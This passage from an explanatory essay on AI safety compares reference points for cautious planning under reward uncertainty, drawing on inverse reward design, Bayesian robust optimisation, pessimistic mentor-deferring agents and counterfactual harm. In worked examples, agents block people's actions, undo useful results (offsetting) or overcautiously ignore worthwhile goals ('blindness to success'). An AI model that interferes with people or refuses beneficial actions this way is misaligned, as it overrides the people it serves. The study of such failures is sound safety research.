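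This changes if the robot gets a single reward for the delivery. With a reward of 10 and 20 steps left, leaving the book with the colleague yields 10 − 20 · 0.2 = 6, while taking it back after three steps yields 10 − 3 · 0.2 = 9.4. This is offsetting, as with the initial inaction baseline, but the robot undoes only what goes against Alice's apparent past wishes. If she seemed to want vases whole, a robot that has rescued one from the belt has no reason to let it break. Offsetting is a mistake when those wishes have changed or the old state never reflected them. If Bob's room was messy because he was busy, a robot that gets a single reward for tidying it may mess it up again.

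Shah and colleagues suggested splitting θ_Alice into Alice's task and the conditions she respected while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot would keep only the conditions and add its own task. Shah and colleagues had no method for making the split, but thought it might help to model several people with different goals, since those people would all share the conditions.

They also tried putting the specified reward into the prior, by assuming before looking at s₀ that Alice's reward was probably close to θ_spec. The conflict remains, although this looks more principled than adding the two rewards together. Alice gives the robot a task because she wants to change something in a state she has already arranged, so her instruction will differ in a predictable direction from the reward that explains s₀. In their tests the two methods performed about equally well, but adding the rewards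 was slightly more robust.

Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, called this pull toward the observed state a "status quo bias" and placed the inference inside an assistance game. The robot uses what it learns from s₀ as its prior over the person's reward and updates that prior as they interact. Alice's request for the book is then evidence that she no longer wants it on the shelf. If the robot concludes that she doesn't, it has no reason to put the book back, even if it is rewarded only once for the delivery. The designer no longer has to choose λ, but has to specify how much weight a request gets against the years Alice left the book where it was.

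## Why does worst-case planning over rewards need a reference point?

An agent that plans for the worst case may change its plan if a constant is added to every total reward under one hypothesis, whereas an agent that maximises expected reward will not. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work on inverse reward design, the robot plans for the least favourable reward function that is still plausible given the one the designer wrote. Which reward function is least favourable depends on where each hypothesis sets its zero, and people's behaviour gives no information about where that is.

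### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee. A reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee predicts this choice, but so does a reward of 101 for tea and 100 for coffee. The choice still can't distinguish these rewards if we allow for mistakes. In the model of choice that Jeon and colleagues used, for example, adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of each option's probability by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

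Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a similar result for their own method, in which rewards are weighted sums of features. Shifting a feature by a fixed amount adds a constant to the reward, and the size of the constant depends on the weights. They showed that such a shift in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. The programmer therefore chooses where each feature's zero is, and no evidence of this kind can correct the choice.

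The choice of reference point can decide whether a robot interferes. Suppose a colleague is about to wipe a whiteboard and the robot cannot ask its principal what to do. The designer's feature is 1 if the notes are on the board and 0 if the board is clean, and the robot thinks the weight on it could be −1 or +1. Letting the colleague wipe the board scores 0 under either weight, while blocking the colleague scores −1 at worst, so a robot that plans for the worst case stands aside. The designer could describe the same board with a feature that is 1 if it is clean and 0 if it has notes. Standing aside would then score −1 at worst and blocking would score 0, so the robot would block the colleague.

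### The same preferences, two decisions

In the next example, the stakes differ between the two hypotheses. A person is about to change something, and the agent can leave them alone or block them. Under hypothesis 1, leaving them alone scores 5 and blocking scores 4. Under hypothesis 2, leaving them alone scores 0 and blocking scores 2.

| How rewards are measured | Leave (hypothesis 1, 2) | Worst | Block (hypothesis 1, 2) | Worst | Decision |
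|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5, 0 | 0 | 4, 2 | 2 | block |
| With 10 added under hypothesis 2 | 5, 10 | 5 | 4, 12 | 4 | leave |
| Relative to leaving | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | −1 | leave |
| Relative to blocking | 1, −2 | −2 | 0, 0 | 0 | block |

Adding 10 to both of hypothesis 2's scores makes the agent stop blocking, even though hypothesis 2 still favours blocking by 2 and so nobody's preferences have changed. Before the addition, hypothesis 2 gives the lower score for both plans, so the agent behaves as if hypothesis 2 were true. Afterwards, hypothesis 1 gives the lower score for both, so the agent behaves as if hypothesis 1 were true. Adding any constant above 4 reverses the decision.

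Other cautious rules share this weakness. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested some planners that take the worst case and others that subtract the variance of the reward from its average. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, subtracting the variance gives 2.5 − 6.25 = −3.75 for leaving and 3 − 1 = 2 for blocking, so the agent blocks. If 10 is added to both rewards under hypothesis 2, leaving gets 7.5 − 6.25 = 1.25 and blocking gets 8 − 16 = −8, so the agent no longer blocks.

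The last two rows of the table remove the arbitrary constant by subtracting what a fixed reference plan would earn under the same hypothesis. The agent then chooses the plan ξ that makes

minᵢ [Vᵢ(ξ) − Vᵢ(ξ_ref)]

as large as possible, where Vᵢ(ξ) is the total reward of plan ξ under hypothesis i. The reference plan always scores 0. Another plan can score above 0 only if it earns more than the reference plan under every hypothesis, so the agent departs from the reference only if all the hypotheses favour the departure. When they disagree, the agent stays with the reference.

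Rescaling the rewards doesn't affect this condition, since a doubled loss is still a loss. A hypothesis's probability doesn't affect it either, as long as the agent considers that hypothesis. In practice, the agent considers a random sample of hypotheses, and Liampas used samples of 10 and 100. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 63% chance in a sample of 100, so the sample size partly determines how cautious the agent is.

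The stricter variant of worst-case planning, which takes the minimum separately at each step, can keep an agent at the reference even when leaving would be better under every hypothesis. Suppose a two-step plan gains 3 and then loses 1 under hypothesis 1, and loses 1 and then gains 3 under hypothesis 2. It is 2 better than the reference under both, but its step-by-step worst case is −1 − 1 = −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still found this variant substantially more robust in their tests, and they suspected the reason was their limited sample of weights. With a single minimum over the whole trajectory, one sampled set of weights has to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

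### The references tried in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that the zero was arbitrary and compared three ways of fixing it.

- **The initial state.** The features of the starting state count as zero. A very uncertain agent then stays where it is, or tries to, which they considered desirable.
- **Behaviour in training.** The average features of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment count as zero. An uncertain agent then tries to reproduce those features.
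- **All possible trajectories.** From each reward wᵢ · φ(ξ), the designer subtracts log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ, the logarithm of a normalising constant. This is roughly the best total available under wᵢ, so a plan scores well if it comes close to the best under every hypothesis.

They compared the three references on Lavaland, a set of gridworlds with dirt, grass and lava. This was a preliminary test to choose a planner for their main experiment. The training reference did best, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. The robot usually had a path much like those it had in training. They expected the right choice of reference to vary with the situation. The test provides no evidence about interference because only the robot moves in Lavaland, and it did not include inaction as a reference.

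The normalising constant has some appeal because it makes no single plan the default. In the illustration, leaving scores −0.31 and −2.13 under the two hypotheses, and blocking scores −1.31 and −0.13. The agent blocks, and adding 10 under hypothesis 2 makes no difference. But the result now depends on which other plans exist. Suppose a third plan is worth 8 under hypothesis 1 and −10 under hypothesis 2. The agent never chooses it, because its worst case is about −12. But it raises the constant under hypothesis 1, so leaving now scores −3.07 there and blocking −4.07. These are now the two plans' worst cases, so the agent leaves the person alone. A designer who adds or forgets an option could therefore change whether the agent interferes, even in cases where it would never use that option.

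### Which reference stops people from bringing in something new?

Suppose a colleague in the robot's office is about to drink a mug of coffee and then bring in a 3D printer. The robot's features record whether the mug is full and whether there is a printer, and the weight on each may be −1 or +1. The worst case for a feature with value φ and reference c is then

min over w of w · (φ − c) = −|φ − c|

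which is an impact penalty with c as its baseline. The table shows the score per step once the colleague has acted or the robot has stopped them. In training, the mug was full half the time and there was never a printer.

| Reference | Coffee drunk | Coffee kept from colleague | Printer brought in | Printer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Behaviour in training | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
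| Inaction | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the initial state as its reference, the robot has a reason to stop both changes. With the training reference, it is indifferent about the coffee, because full and empty mugs were equally common in training, but it has a reason to keep out the printer and anything else that was absent from training, whoever brings it in. The training reference can also make the robot restore something familiar. If a radio was always playing in training and the real office is quiet, a robot that is unsure whether people like the radio will turn it on.

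With inaction as the reference, the robot lets the colleague do both but is still reluctant to bring in a printer of its own. If the reference is having done nothing since the start of the episode, a robot that is unsure whether anyone wants a vase whole also has a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt, as with the initial inaction baseline. Using inaction as the reference can also make the robot too reluctant to intervene. If a visitor is about to shred a contract and this is a disaster under 99 of the robot's 100 sampled rewards, the one remaining sample is enough to stop the robot from intervening.

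### The price of avoiding novelty

The caution that would keep the robot in Hadfield-Menell et al. away from a pot of gold has a wider drawback when a robot applies it to other people's actions. Suppose the colleague's printer is worth 10 under 99 of 100 equally likely hypotheses and −1 under the last. Letting the printer in is worth 9.89 on average, but a robot with the training reference keeps it out because of that last hypothesis.

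Liampas observed this kind of caution in 12-by-12 gridworlds. The cautious planners tended to stay near the starting square because the reward for going further was small compared with the penalty for uncertainty. He called the tendency to ignore a worthwhile goal "blindness to success". He also pointed out that a strong enough aversion to uncertainty could make an agent choose a harmful action if it were certain about that action's reward and uncertain about the rewards for all the others.

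Liampas's agent became less cautious as it learned. It asked a simulated person, who knew the true reward, which of several reward functions worked best in each environment. Once little uncertainty about the reward remained, the cautious planner performed as well as one that maximised expected reward. This took about 40 updates of the posterior in an experiment that kept introducing new features, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. A real designer would answer less reliably than the simulated one, and might not be available when the colleague arrives with the printer.

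### A demonstrator as the reference

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, thought the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A car should slow down for a strange object on the road, but a robot vacuum cleaner has less to fear from a floor pattern it has never seen. Their agent maximises

λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ]

where ψ measures how well a policy does, E[ψ] is its average over the posterior, and CVaR[ψ], the conditional value at risk, is its average over the worst few per cent of the posterior. The designer sets λ between 0 for the most caution and 1 for none. For ψ, the designer can use either the policy's total reward or that total minus what a human demonstrator would have earned. The difference is known as baseline regret.

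The two measures led to different behavior in a gridworld with red and white squares. The agent saw a demonstration that used only white squares, so it had evidence that red was worse but not of how much worse. From some squares that the demonstrator never visited, the shortest way out crossed red. With λ = 0 and the average taken over the worst 5% of the posterior, the agent took a shortcut through a red square when judged on total reward, but avoided red completely when judged against the demonstrator.

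The posterior was the same in both cases, so the reference explains the difference. Some hypotheses penalize white squares too, and red squares only slightly more. When the agent judges a route by its total reward, these hypotheses have the most influence because they heavily penalize a long walk over white squares, so the agent shortens its route. When the agent compares its route with the demonstrator's, much of that penalty cancels because the demonstrator also crossed white squares, and the hypotheses that heavily penalize red squares have the most influence.

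Without a reference point, a more cautious agent can also intervene more. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, a factory can replace ageing machine parts or do nothing, which is cheaper on average but might turn out to be very expensive. The agent that maximised expected reward never replaced a part, while the most cautious agent always replaced parts in the oldest machines. If the designer had compared the agent's reward with the reward for doing nothing, even the most cautious agent would never have replaced a part. This is because replacing parts loses money on average relative to doing nothing, and an average over the worst cases can't be higher than the overall average.

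The reference matters less as λ rises. If the two hypotheses in the leaving-and-blocking illustration are equally likely, blocking scores 0.5 more than leaving on average but 1 less in the worst case. An agent with leaving as its reference therefore blocks only when λ exceeds 2/3. An agent with blocking as its reference blocks at any λ.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* explains that an agent with this objective can outperform the demonstrator where it is confident about the reward, while imitating them where it isn't. But when it is unsure, it also imitates how the demonstrator treats other people. Whether an unsure robot lets the colleague pass with the printer would depend on whether it learned from a receptionist who let everybody through or a security guard who stopped everybody.

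### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case over models of how the world works. It observes its reward directly at every step, as a number between 0 and 1. This removes the freedom to add constants, because a model with a constant added would predict different numbers from the ones the agent sees. The agent keeps its most probable models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, and maximises the lowest expected reward among them. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of an impact penalty.)

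The agent also has a mentor, who can choose an action for it. It defers to the mentor if its own best plan is worth 0 in the worst case, and sometimes if it thinks the mentor might do much better.

The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Take any such event and the true model of the world. A second model makes the same predictions until the event happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. Nothing the agent sees before the event can make the second model less probable relative to the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore still has the second model in its set, and any action that brings about the event is worth 0 in the worst case. The agent chooses something else, or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event on its own is at least

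1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true model and c is how probable the second model is relative to it. With invented values of w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a guarantee of 99% requires β = 0.99999.

The theorem also applies when the agent first stands aside while somebody brings in a printer, because standing aside is an action. If the agent has never blocked anyone, blocking is unprecedented too. With β high enough to cover both events, the agent very probably does neither on its own, and the mentor decides. At a lower β, the agent's set of models might include one that predicts disaster after the printer arrives but none that predicts disaster after blocking, in which case the agent would block. One harmless printer is enough to rule out the model that predicts disaster, because that model predicts a reward of 0, and Cohen and Hutter assume that actual rewards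 are always above 0. The first reward after the printer arrives therefore refutes it.

This agent therefore encounters novelty mainly through the mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent defers less and less often and that in the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor. It can also improve on the mentor in familiar situations. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. These results describe an ideal agent. When its models are rich, it needs far more computing power than a practical agent could have, and Cohen and Hutter gave no practical algorithm for that case.

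### Bewley's status quo

The rule of departing from a reference only when doing so is better under every hypothesis has an older counterpart in economics. Bewley's *Knightian decision theory* (1986) studied people who don't know the probabilities they face, and dropped the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options. As *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) explains, a person in this theory considers a set of probability distributions and strictly prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them.

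Many pairs of options are then unranked, so Bewley added an inertia assumption, under which a person accepts an alternative to the status quo only if they prefer it. If the two hypotheses in the illustration stood for two probability distributions, neither leaving nor blocking would be preferable, and the person would keep to whichever was the status quo. Each comparison in Bewley's theory takes place within a single distribution, so the theory needs a reference point only to settle choices between unranked options.

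Critics find the requirement of full agreement too strict. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) proposes a rule that ranks more pairs, under which one option beats another if both its worst case and its best case are better. This works for Bewley's problem, where the person has one utility function throughout. For an agent unsure of the reward, it would make the ranking depend on the arbitrary constant again. With the original numbers, blocking has the better worst case and leaving has the better best case, so the rule doesn't rank them. Adding 3.5 to both options' scores under hypothesis 2 gives leaving 5 and 3.5 and blocking 4 and 5.5, so the rule now ranks blocking higher.

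### Harm and the default action

An agent may need a reference point even if it knows exactly what people want. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) asked how to define harm in a way an algorithm could use. They began with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, so an agent that counts only survivors has no preference. Doctors favour treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without treatment.

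Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected value of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U is the person's utility, and U(default) is what it would have been on this occasion had the agent taken a default action. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. The agent maximises utility minus λ times the harm, and any λ above 0 makes it choose treatment 1.

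The default affects the agent's choice only because the agent gives harm extra weight, λ. Benefit is the harm formula with the two utilities swapped, and Richens and colleagues proved that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. The default's expected utility is the same for every action the agent compares, so it doesn't affect the choice when λ = 0.

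What counts as harm depends on the default. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when assessing a medicine, and standard clinical practice when assessing a negligent decision. If treatment 1 is standard practice, a doctor who gives no treatment harms the 30% of patients whom it would have saved, but the same doctor harms nobody if the default is no treatment.

In another example, Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, although the trade can only help her, and it cancels the investment if it is cautious enough. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone never lowers her expected return. But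 if the default were to cancel, leaving the investment alone would count as harm whenever the return fell below $80, which happens about 42% of the time. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant would then cancel.

According to Richens and colleagues, an agent that learns from people's feedback still needs a default. They proved that if an agent's objective depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, some change in how outcomes come about will lead it to cause needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. The proof assumes that people's utility depends on outcomes and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. It also uses their own definition of harm, so it is less convincing to someone who thinks a missed benefit is as bad as an equal harm.

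Avoiding harm in this sense can mean sacrificing little benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole with a zero dose as the default, a dose slightly lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition of harm that uses a default level of utility instead of a default action, partly to avoid treating every failure to benefit someone as harm. The verdict still depends on the default, and the paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about which default to use, for example in cases of euthanasia. Suppose a robot stands by while a leaking pipe ruins a colleague's notes, which it could have saved. The robot has harmed the colleague if the default is the colleague's utility with the notes intact, but has only failed to help if the default is the colleague's utility with the notes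 ruined.
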